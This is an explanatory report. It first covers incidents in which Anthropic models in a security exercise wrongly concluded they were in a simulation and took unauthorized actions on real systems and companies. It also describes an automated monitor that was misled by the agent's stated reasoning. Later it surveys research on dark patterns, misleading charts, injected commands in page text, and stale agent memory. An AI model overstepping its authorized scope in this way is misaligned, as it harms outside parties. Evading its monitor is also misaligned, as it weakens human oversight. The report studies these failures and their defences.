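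The change over the course of the run is harder to defend. When the researchers paused the transcript shortly after the model had committed to its plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. Evidence that the internet was real accumulated throughout the run, so the model should have acknowledged the possibility more often as it went on.

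Doubting that a system was simulated didn't necessarily change what Mythos 5 did. In replays from just before it committed to the upload, the researchers added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. It stopped uploading the package to the real registry only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated registry in 22% of replays.

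The internal research model checked more thoroughly. After its assigned target shut down, it used about 50,000 tokens of reasoning and ran a series of tests to determine whether its internet access was real. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model classed 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, whereas a separate copy, shown the same items one at a time, classed 66% that way. The original model concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays.

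The model then mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. This was the most encouraging moment in Anthropic's July account, but it may have been luck. In replays from the point of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

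After failing to find the flag in some 1,800 actions, Opus 4.7 discovered a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It wrote that the site and its users were real, but treated the company as part of the exercise because it could reach it and the names matched. Evidence that the company was real did not make the model ask whether the company was off limits. With a registration record added that showed a years-old business, it still engaged with the company's system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of that was harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

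Mythos 5's written reasoning that it was in a simulation, with nothing real at stake, also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic ran over the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read that reasoning, and about half when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results. A monitor that reads the agent's explanation is therefore not an independent check on the facts that the explanation gets wrong.

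### An operational failure or an alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). Several facts support this. The prompts contained a false statement and left out the limits of the exercise. The models had open access to the internet, so they didn't have to break out of anything to reach it. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed until the July review.

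Some of the models also had no working way to end an impossible task. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the task running. When the researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task, it used the command every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working command of this kind would probably have prevented both incidents.

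But the open connection explains only how the models reached real systems. What they did there also depended on which model was running. The clearest evidence comes from replays that started when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Given the same transcript and the same false prompt, Mythos 5 held back on its next turn in about 23% of replays, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back in all of them.

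Mythos 5's training offers a partial explanation. Anthropic trained one version on impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting that they were impossible. The company released another version, trained without these tasks, which employees preferred. It now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more such training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic has not found a single root cause, and suggests that training mostly in simulated environments may also make models more likely to assume they are in a simulation when unsure.

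By September, Anthropic had written that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said, and it attributed the incidents partly to Claude's biased reasoning and recklessness. It still holds that isolated environments would have prevented them. The two explanations can both be true, since either isolation or a more cautious model would have protected the victims.

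Another incident suggests that the false prompt was not essential. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain this incident.

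Anthropic also said in July, more tentatively, that the incidents fitted the idea that more advanced models respond better, since only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. The company warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. That warning was justified, because the models had different tasks, saw different evidence and went wrong in different ways, and the newest model's stop turned out to be rare.

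The later replays put nine models in the same situations and show no steady improvement. At the point where the internal model had turned to its neighbours' machines, Opus 4.6 held back in about 85% of replays and the newer Opus 5 in almost none. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 21% for Opus 4.6. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also correct whenever they concluded that they were in a simulation.

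Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models, ran the tests and used its own models to grade many of the results. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can examine it. Irregular told Axios that it has been conducting its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents with access to staff and further transcripts. METR's report of 5 November 2026 on the pace of Anthropic's research is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

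### What could have told the agents the truth

At PocketOS, the agent needed to know which services and environments used the volume. It could presumably have found this by looking up the volume's identifier in Railway's records, whatever environment it was working in. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane could have quickly told the agent whether he wanted anything deleted. If the agent's token had been limited to web domains, the deletion request would have failed regardless of what the agent believed.

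The mirror was easier to check. Windows marks junctions in directory listings, so the agent could have looked up where each of the 614 led before deleting its contents. In the Opus 5 case, comparing the database's address with that of the live site's database might have been enough, if the site and the test system had separate databases.

Opus 4.7 needed a list of the systems it was allowed to attack or, failing that, a reason to ask who had given permission. Another test of whether the company was real would not have helped. A matching name and an open connection are poor evidence of permission, because a stranger's website can have both.

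The people who ran the exercise could have discovered that the statement "no internet access" was false by trying to reach an outside server from one of the test machines before the first run. Mythos 5 and the internal research model had a harder problem, because a sufficiently good simulation can imitate any single sign of reality and they had nobody to ask during the run. But they did not need certainty to decide what to do. Stopping unnecessarily would have meant a failed exercise, while continuing in error meant breaking into a stranger's systems, so even a small chance that the target was real was a reason to stop. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 to estimate that chance, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%.

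## Buttons, charts and page text that mislead agents using a screen

Some companies design web pages to push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, for example by adding a warranty to the basket and hiding the link that removes it. Researchers call these tricks dark patterns. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) uses the term only for deliberate deception within the page itself, which excludes clumsy design and ordinary advertising. Designers aimed these tricks at people, but agents that shop and fill in forms now meet them too.

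### How an agent reads a page

An agent can read a page from a screenshot, the page's structure, or both. The structure is the code the browser uses to draw the page, including its text, links and form fields. An agent that works from a screenshot alone gives the coordinates of the point to click. Some harnesses instead print a number on each button and link in the screenshot, and the model answers with the number of the one to click.

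A screenshot usually shows only the visible part of the page, so it can miss a ticked box further down. The page structure includes that box, but Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that agents reading the structure tend to go through elements in code order and ignore how prominent they look. The page may also change after the agent reads it but before it clicks.

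An agent often can't confirm what a button does from the page alone, because the effect can depend on code on the site's server. The agent infers it from the button's wording, size and position, as people do. A large "Continue" button at the bottom of a form usually leads to the next page, and deceptive pages exploit that expectation. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, measured 497 deceptive pages and found that the misleading element covered more than twice the area of the correct one on average. They had generated 297 of the pages themselves, so the figure partly reflects their own idea of what a deceptive page looks like.

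People tend to skip small print, but a model reads whatever text it receives and may treat a sentence in a privacy policy as an instruction. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 234 altered web pages, including some with harmful commands hidden in privacy-policy pop-ups. These commands worked 66% to 74% of the time on agents running GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek. Of 39 people who faced the same pages, 97.4% also accepted a malicious policy, probably because they hadn't read it.

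### A "Continue" button that buys a protection plan

Suppose the retailer asks an agent to order one barcode scanner for €240, with free delivery. The checkout page has a large green "Continue" button. Small grey text below explains that continuing adds a two-year protection plan for €39, and a plain link further down reads "No thanks". The agent clicks the green button.

Before the click, the grey text is the direct evidence that the button adds the plan. The "No thanks" link is also a clue, because there would be little reason to offer a way to decline if the button only opened the next page. The page's structure might contain a form field for the plan, but the server can add the plan without one.

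After the click, the basket shows two items and a total of €279. This is the best evidence because the agent can compare it with the request without interpreting any button's wording. The mistake is also still easy to fix at this point. The receipt would show the same mismatch, but by then fixing it would require a refund from the retailer.

Suppose instead that the shop added the plan when the agent put the scanner in the basket. "Continue" then does what its label suggests, and every click is correct, yet the order is still wrong. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built a defence around this case in *Before Acting, Change the State*. The agent can still catch the mistake by checking the basket, but not by studying the button more closely. In both versions, the precondition for paying is that the basket contains one scanner and nothing else, and that the total is €240.

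### How often agents fall for deceptive pages

Cuvin and colleagues tested six agents on 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on stored copies of real ones. Each agent attempted each task ten times. On the generated sites, the traps worked in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, depending on the agent, compared with 31.0% for people. On the real pages, they worked in 55.0% to 71.4%, against 33.4% for people. When the researchers removed the traps from the generated sites, the agents completed nearly every task, so the traps caused the failures.

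These rates don't measure the risk on an average website, because the researchers chose pages that contained traps and used an agent's trial runs to make the generated pages harder. The gap between agents and people depends on the type of trap. For hidden extras such as the protection plan, people fell for the trap 54.5% of the time and the agents between 50.0% and 86.2%.

Tang and colleagues tested six agents on 16 manipulative designs, each on its own purpose-built website. All six resisted false urgency, popularity claims and attempts to shame the user. The four agents that combined a general model with browser-control software left a harmful default setting in place. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Claude's computer-use agent, stopped to ask the user.

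The result for popularity claims conflicts with that of Cuvin and colleagues, whose agents fell for such claims in 60% to 94% of attempts. The tasks may explain the difference. A request to buy "the best" air fryer may lead an agent to treat popularity as evidence of quality, whereas the agents in Tang and colleagues' tests often took the first or cheapest item. Tang and colleagues used only one website per design, so their study cannot confirm this explanation.

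An agent that rarely clicks misleading elements isn't necessarily careful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an undefended agent using GLM-4.6V-Flash clicked the misleading element in only 4% of tasks. But it completed just 9.5%, and in most of the rest it clicked neither the right element nor the misleading one.

### Misleading charts

Charts on a page can also mislead an agent. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) built 140 pairs of tasks in which an agent reads a chart on a dashboard, chooses an option on a form and submits it. The tasks in each pair are identical except that one has a clean chart and the other has a misleading one, with a flaw such as a reversed axis, a selective time range or a caption that contradicts the data. Human reviewers confirmed that an agent could still work out the right answer from the misleading chart.

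Across 13 recent models, the average success rate fell from 77.4% with clean charts to 43.2% with misleading ones. When the chart was misleading, models failed almost half of the tasks they had solved with the clean version. In 616 of these 689 failures, the model submitted the wrong answer that the chart suggested.

Random variation between runs probably explains little of this. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4, the researchers ran the clean tasks twice, adding some guidance the second time. The agent then failed only 6 of the 112 tasks it had solved the first time.

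One task asked for the city's largest source of water. The chart gave groundwater the tallest bar, although the printed figures were 29.8% for groundwater and 41.2% for surface water. Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater. At the next step it listed the two figures, which had been on the screen from the start, then changed its selection to surface water and submitted the right answer. The researchers picked this run as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how often agents recover.

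### Whether stronger models do better

Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL and found that the larger models fell for more traps, with the rate rising from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more raised its rate from 37.6% to 71.2%, but more reasoning made no difference for OpenAI's o3.

They conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but part of the increase may occur because less capable models often fail before they reach a trap, such as the protection plan at checkout. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of tasks, and in about half of its attempts it neither finished nor triggered the trap.

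However, longer reasoning seems to have directly caused some failures. With little room to reason, Gemini dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With more room, it closed the same pop-up but later treated it as a sign that the advertised air fryer was worthwhile, and bought that one.

In newer results, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between a model's success rate with clean charts and the share of those successes it keeps when the charts mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest success rate with clean charts, 60.7%, but kept the third-largest share of its successes. GPT-5.5 solved 83.6% of the clean tasks and kept the second-smallest share.

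The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the test did best on misleading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 51.4% of them, compared with 37.1% for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 54.3%, compared with 48.6% for Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both did slightly worse than the versions before them. General ability is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will resist a misleading page, though the latest models may be improving.

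### Missing the evidence or pressing on

An agent that buys the protection plan may have missed the grey text, or it may have read the text and carried on to finish the order. Pointing out the text helps only if the agent missed it.

There is good evidence that agents often fail to notice manipulation. In Tang and colleagues' tests, no agent recognised a manipulation in its written reasoning in more than six of the 16 tasks. When Cuvin and colleagues put a general description of dark patterns in the prompt, the average success rate of four agents rose from 23.4% to 42.6%. When a second model pointed out the suspicious element on each page, it rose to 58.3%. Many of the original failures must therefore have happened because the agents didn't recognise the manipulation.

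But some agents noticed the deception and went ahead anyway. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, the website slipped an extra item into the basket. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate and checked out anyway, whereas 70% of the people who did this task alone avoided the trap. In another task, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed a ticked box that allowed the site to share the user's data, and left it ticked. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user, especially when protection takes extra steps. However, the agents may have left the box ticked because they thought the task required it.

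Some agents noticed the trick but reasoned badly about it. One of Cuvin and colleagues' pages asked users whether they opposed not allowing the site to share their data. The agent recognised the double negative as deceptive and worked out that "oppose not allowing" meant "allow". It still answered yes, while explaining that it did not want to share the data. According to the researchers, reasoning errors accounted for most of the failures that remained after they added warnings.

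An agent's written reasoning is imperfect evidence for any of these explanations. This is especially true of Operator, which gave its reasons only when asked afterwards, as the PocketOS agent did.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues avoids this problem by changing what the agent has to do. Their defence, Veer, normally removes an unwanted extra and then lets the agent continue. Agents completed 86.4% of tasks with this help, but only 51.1% with a version that just blocked the harmful click. This suggests that many agents fail to correct the page even when the click is blocked.

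### What the defences achieve

Yang and colleagues compared several defences on 88 tasks with one trap each. The tasks come from TrickyArena, a set of test websites introduced in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025). The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna throughout. Each task accounts for about one percentage point, so small differences mean little.

| Defence | Fell for the trap | Completed the task | Completed it without the trap |
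|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 80.7% | 60.2% |
| Warning in the prompt | 17.0% | 80.7% | 69.3% |
| Second model that points out traps | 27.3% | 80.7% | 62.5% |
| Written guidance from Zhang and colleagues' method | 34.1% | 86.4% | 56.8% |
| Veer, blocking only | about 11% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Veer, removing the extra | 4.5% | 86.4% | 85.2% |

A warning is easy to add and helped here without reducing task completion. It helps less with misleading charts. When Li and colleagues told six models to check the axes, labels and values, success with these charts rose only from 40.8% to 45.6%. They also gave an agent running GPT-5.4 a seven-step checking procedure. The agent solved 20 misleading tasks it had previously failed, but failed 17 it had previously solved.

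Using a second model to point out traps gave mixed results compared with putting a warning in the prompt. The second model worked clearly better in Cuvin and colleagues' tests but worse on the 88 tasks in the table. On WebDecept, a set of deceptive shopping tasks that Yang and colleagues also used, the trap rate was 12.4% with the second model and 26.7% with the warning.

Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to inspect each click before it happens. It receives the screenshot, the task and the click's coordinates, and labels the click as correct, useless or a trap. Only clicks labeled correct go through. During training, the penalty for approving a trap was about ten times the penalty for rejecting a correct click. A third model then used the remaining errors to write guidance for the second model's prompt.

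In their tests on 200 tasks, the trap rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the agent that fell for the most traps, dropped from 23.5% to 1.5%, and its success rate rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. With a smaller inspector, the trap rate fell to zero, but the success rate fell to 35.5%. The researchers don't report how often the inspector rejected good clicks, but the drop in success suggests that the smaller one often did. The paper also states a limit of three steps per task but reports averages of 16 to 29 steps for undefended agents, so its claimed time savings are hard to interpret.

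Without the trained inspector, the guidance did not reduce the trap rate on the 88 tasks, and in the researchers' own tests it raised one agent's rate from 2.0% to 4.5%. The inspector also checks only one screenshot at a time. It can read the grey text under the "Continue" button, but it approves or rejects the click before the basket shows €279.

False alarms matter more as traps become rarer. Suppose an inspector catches 90% of harmful clicks and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If one click in a hundred is harmful, about 85% of its alarms will be false.

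Before each action, Veer predicts the outcome from the current page and what it has seen earlier, then compares this with the user's request. If the order would include a protection plan the user didn't request, Veer plans the clicks to remove it, carries them out one at a time and checks the page after each. On the 315 WebDecept tasks, it let through one trap, while the undefended agent fell for 37.5%. Veer completed 41.0% of all tasks, compared with 47.6% for the undefended agent, but some tasks could not be completed safely. On the 225 that could, Veer completed 57.3%, compared with 50.2% for the undefended agent.

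Yang and colleagues were testing their own method. Every task in these comparisons contained a trap, so the results don't show how often Veer would interfere with pages without traps, for instance by removing a delivery upgrade that the user wanted.

Human review helped in Tang and colleagues' study, though less than their summary suggests. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone, then reviewed recordings of Operator doing the other eight and could stop the recording at any point. Reviewers avoided the trap more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it. The average avoidance rate was 72% for people working alone and about 85% for reviewers. Part of the gain came from reviewers ending the task when Operator did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the trap though it left the task unfinished. People also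 noticed less manipulation when reviewing, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

Reviewers did worst in the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation. When a website falsely implied that users had to register, for example, only 25% of reviewers avoided registering. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, may have contributed, but it is also hard to decide whether to approve an action without knowing what is wrong. At the retailer's checkout, it would probably be easier to answer a question that showed the €279 total next to the €240 in the request than one that only asked whether to continue.

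## Readings that were true and have gone out of date

The retailer's agent can read the basket correctly, find one scanner at €240, and still overpay if the shop raises the price before the agent clicks "Buy". The time between observing the state and acting on it is the check-to-use gap, which security researchers call time-of-check to time-of-use. It lasts seconds at a checkout page and months when an agent relies on the note from March that orders_test is no longer in use.

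Whether it relies on an earlier look at the screen or on a stored note, the agent acts on a reading that was true when somebody took it. The remedies differ because rechecking takes different amounts of work. Software can look at the screen again before every click, but an agent with hundreds of stored notes can't recheck them all before every task, so it has to choose which ones to check.

### From screenshot to click

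An agent that works from a screen takes a screenshot, waits while the model chooses an action, and then clicks. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed this cycle on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The gap between screenshot and click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. The sample is small, and the gap depends on the model; in a later trial, Qwen3.6-plus took 35.2 seconds.

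People also pause before they click, but they keep watching the screen and usually notice when something pops up. The agent sees nothing new until its next screenshot.

Most changes during the gap are harmless. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the harmful ones with two conditions:

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

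Here $s_c$ is the state of the page when the agent observes it, $s_u$ is the state when the agent acts, and $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is the element or value that the action $a$ refers to in state $s$. A new advert at the bottom of the page meets only the first condition, but one that covers the button the agent is about to click meets both.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Layout.** The Forbes home page can load an advert over the spot where a reader would click to continue, so the click opens the advert.
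- **Data.** A ticket costs $500 when the agent compares it with the user's limit of $600, and $700 when the agent clicks. The button hasn't moved, and the click lands exactly where the agent intended.
- **Expiry.** A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it. If the model always needs longer than the password lasts, every new attempt fails in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. All ten agents failed every data and expiry case, and seven also failed every layout case. The other three passed all the layout cases because they identified a button by its place in the page's code instead of by its coordinates on the screen. If the button moved, they still clicked the right one, and if it disappeared, the click usually just failed. Coordinates have the same weakness as the line numbers in the file edits described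 earlier, since both remain valid after something else has moved into that position.

These failure rates don't show how often pages change at the wrong moment in ordinary use, because the researchers scheduled the changes on their own pages and picked real sites known to change.

### Looking again before the click

Xu's remedy is a short program that runs between the model's decision and the click. It doesn't use a second model. For each click, it does the following:

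1. It takes a fresh screenshot.
2. It cuts out a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point from both the old and the new screenshot, and scores how similar their structure is. A score of 1 means the squares are identical. If the score is below 0.92, it cancels the click.
3. It compares the rest of the screen and counts the pixels whose brightness has changed by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. If they make up more than 0.2% of the total, it cancels the click.
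4. It compares the list of open windows with the earlier list. If a new window has a word such as "security", "alert" or "warning" in its title, it cancels the click.
5. If none of these comparisons has cancelled the click, it lets the click go ahead.

In 180 trials with Claude Opus 4.6, Xu visibly changed the screen after the agent took its screenshot, and the program cancelled the click every time. It added less than a tenth of a second per action and raised no false alarms in 30 trials without interference. The two pixel comparisons accounted for all the detections, so the window list added nothing in these tests.

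Thirty trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. The rate would also depend on what else is on the screen. On a full-HD display, 0.2% of the screen is a patch of about 64 by 64 pixels, so a video playing in another window would probably block every click. After each cancelled click, the agent also has to look and think again, which opens a new gap of several seconds.

The program misses changes that leave no visible trace. In another 45 trials, Xu altered a web page so that it looked the same but sent the agent's order to a different address. The program allowed 44 of the agent's clicks and blocked the other only because an unrelated browser animation had changed 0.4% of the screen.

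Jiang and colleagues instead monitor the page's code while the model is thinking. Their program records changes to elements, text and sizes, which can reveal some changes that a screenshot doesn't show. If it has recorded any by the time the agent is ready to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested the program with one of the ten agents, running each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent never failed with the program running, but failed at least once in every case without it, even when its prompt warned it to watch for page updates. The program added a delay of under 0.05 seconds, and about 0.13 seconds remained between its last check and the click.

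But this result counts harmful actions avoided, not tasks completed, so a program that cancelled every click would have scored just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that adverts and other moving parts can set off needless alarms, but they don't report how often this happened. Cancelling a late submission also doesn't help a user whose password has expired, who needs either a faster agent or a password that lasts longer.

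Both programs compare the page with an earlier version of itself. If the shop has raised the scanner's price in its database but the page still shows €240, neither program will find a difference. The shop's server could prevent an order at the old price by accepting it only if the price in the database is still €240, a technique called a conditional write.

### When new information makes an old note false

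Over longer periods, an agent often receives information showing that a note is out of date, but nothing links that information to the note. Suppose a colleague asks the retailer's agent in June to add a table for returned items to orders_test. The request doesn't mention the note from March, but it means the database is in use again.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this kind of connection. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark overturns an earlier one without openly contradicting it. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change in one fact undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers placed the two remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation and asked three questions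 about each scenario. The best of the ordinary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly.

| Kind of question | Example | Same fact changed | Related fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old fact | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new fact | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

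The other models did much worse. Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.3% overall and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. All of them date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

Gemini could usually tell that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but it often went along with a request that assumed the old fact was still true. The engineer's request to delete the unused test database makes the same kind of assumption. An agent might answer correctly if asked whether orders_test was in use, and still delete it when told to.

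Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there. The user could be travelling. The scenarios also concern people's daily lives, so the scores may not carry over to databases and servers.

Software that stores and retrieves notes for the model didn't solve the problem. Chao and colleagues examined one such system, LightMem, running with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. For questions that assumed the old fact, LightMem retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. The old note was usually still in the store and ranked above the new one. When new information arrived, LightMem often found the old note it affected, but marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

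The researchers' prototype, CUPMem, decides which old notes to retire as soon as new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from the first two kinds of question. On requests that depended on the new fact, it scored only 32% and 43%, so an agent that has retired an outdated note may still not act on the new information.

### Which notes agents choose to recheck

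In STALE, the new information was already in the conversation, but the agents in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) had to look it up. Each agent inherited six one-line notes about a business and had to respond to a competitor's price cut. Each note linked to its source record, and the agent could open only two of the six records before deciding.

According to one note, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and must not be repeated. That ban had since been withdrawn in a newer record. If the agent opened the note's source, it would see both records and a line showing which was current.

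When a note contained a ban, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI opened the source record in only 20.1% of runs. Picking two records at random would have reached it 33% of the time. When Nakayashiki removed the ban and left the rest of the note much the same, the models opened the record in 66.9% of runs. The study doesn't establish why. The models may treat a firm ban as settled, and Nakayashiki's earlier work found that agents mostly check the notes that support the plan they already have.

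The agents followed the withdrawn ban in 116 of 150 runs (77.3%). Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two choices with a forced check of the relevant record. Decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 percentage points. When the ban was still in force, the forced check changed almost no decisions, so the agents seem to have responded to what the record contained. Ten other models showed a similar gain, from 92 to 247 out of 250.

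In all 32 runs in which an agent chose to open the right source, it followed the current record. In STALE, by contrast, models often ignored new information they had been shown. The results probably differ because Nakayashiki's archive explicitly stated which record had replaced which, while models in STALE had to work this out themselves.

Agents also opened the right source more often when they were allowed more checks. They opened it in 5.3% of runs with one check, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. With four checks, they did better than random choice, which would have reached the source 67% of the time.

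Forcing the right check isn't practical, because it requires knowing in advance which note is out of date. Nakayashiki therefore added a sentence to the instructions telling agents to prefer notes that state a limit or prohibition on one of the options. In a store where three notes contained such limits, agents allowed two checks opened the right source in 99.7% of runs. Correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150.

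This result probably makes the rule look better than it is, because the outdated ban happened to concern the most tempting option. With only one check, agents following the rule chose the right note 43.7% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three. The rule also wouldn't help the retailer, because "no longer in use" is closer to a permission than a prohibition. An outdated permission can do more harm than an outdated ban, since the company loses a database rather than a discount campaign. A better rule for the retailer would be to start by checking the notes that make an irreversible action seem safe, though nobody has tested that wording in these experiments.

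### A formula for growing doubt

An agent also needs to decide when to recheck a note. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, treat each fact behind a note as something that can change and later change back. Let $q$ be the agent's doubt, meaning the probability that the fact no longer holds. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which a true note becomes false, and $\mu$ the rate at which a false one becomes true again. While the agent has no new evidence, doubt changes at the rate

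$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \lambda(1 - q) - \mu q$$

The first term is the chance that a note which still holds stops holding, and the second is the chance that a false note becomes true again. Solving the equation gives the doubt after a further time $\Delta$:

$$q(t+\Delta) = q_\infty + (q(t) - q_\infty)\,e^{-\kappa\Delta}, \qquad \kappa = \lambda + \mu, \quad q_\infty = \frac{\lambda}{\kappa}$$

Doubt therefore moves towards a long-run level $q_\infty$, quickly at first and then more slowly.

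Suppose that notes like the one about orders_test become false at a rate of $\lambda = 0.02$ a day and true again at $\mu = 0.005$ a day. Then $\kappa = 0.025$ and $q_\infty = 0.8$. If the agent has just confirmed the note, its doubt is zero, and ten days later it is

$$0.8 \times (1 - e^{-0.25}) \approx 0.18$$

Doubt is 0.42 after 30 days and 0.79 after 180 days. It never exceeds 0.8, because an unused database that came back into use may have fallen out of use again. If notes never became true again, doubt would approach 1.

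These daily rates are invented for the example. Time in Wu and colleagues' simulation is measured in steps. The retailer would have to estimate its own daily rates, perhaps from how often similar notes have turned out to be wrong.

### From doubt to a schedule

The value of a check depends on what the agent would do without it. Let $\ell$ be the loss from relying on a note that is false, and $g$ the gain the agent gives up by ignoring a note that is true. Wu and colleagues define the value of resolving the doubt as

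$$\min\{\,q\,\ell,\ (1-q)\,g\,\}$$

Suppose deleting a database in use would cost the retailer €900, while deleting an unused one would save €100. When the chance that the note is wrong is 0.02, a check is worth €18, because the note is almost certainly right. The value peaks at €90 when that chance reaches 0.1. Above 0.1, the agent should no longer rely on the note, so a check helps only if it shows that the note is still right. By day 180 this is unlikely, and the check is worth about €21.

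The same formula gives the time until doubt reaches a chosen threshold $q^*$:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{|q_\infty - q|}{|q_\infty - q^*|}$$

Doubt about the retailer's note starts at zero and reaches the threshold of 0.1 after 5.3 days. If a wrong deletion did no more harm than a correct one did good, the threshold would be 0.5 and the note would expire after 39 days. With a threshold above 0.8, the note would never expire from time alone.

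ERRAND, the scheduler that Wu and colleagues built on these formulas, decides whether to recheck a note by multiplying the value of the check by how often the agent uses the note and how long the answer should stay useful, then dividing by the number of actions the check takes. The agent makes the check only if the result exceeds a minimum, which rises when the budget for checks is running short. The agent therefore doesn't always recheck a note when $\tau$ runs out. If a task happens to touch the thing a note describes, the agent compares it with the note and updates its doubt without a separate check. Notes about frequently visited parts of a system need few extra checks, which leaves the budget for notes the agent rarely tests in its daily work.

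### How well scheduled checks worked

Wu and colleagues tested ERRAND in a simulated world where paths closed and settings and prices changed without notice. An agent running Qwen3-8B, a small model, started with 26 true notes and worked for 2,000 steps. Without rechecking, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on notes that were still true, but on only 6.3% of the steps that relied on notes that had become false.

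The researchers then allowed up to 12 checking actions per hundred steps and compared several ways of using them.

| How the agent chose its checks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| At random | 60.8% |
| At fixed intervals | 61.4% |
| Any doubtful note, whatever the check was worth | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% |

More checking didn't make up for poor choices about what to check. With no limit on checks, the agent that rechecked any doubtful note used 70.7% of its steps for checking and still finished 4.5 points behind the ERRAND agent that had a limit. Without a limit, ERRAND used 11.0% of its steps for checking.

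A timetable worked well only while it matched how fast the facts changed. In another simulated world, the researchers set the interval for each note from published estimates of how long such facts last. An agent using these intervals succeeded 68.3% of the time at first, but only 46.7% once the facts were changing at rates that no longer matched the estimates. ERRAND's success rate stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%.

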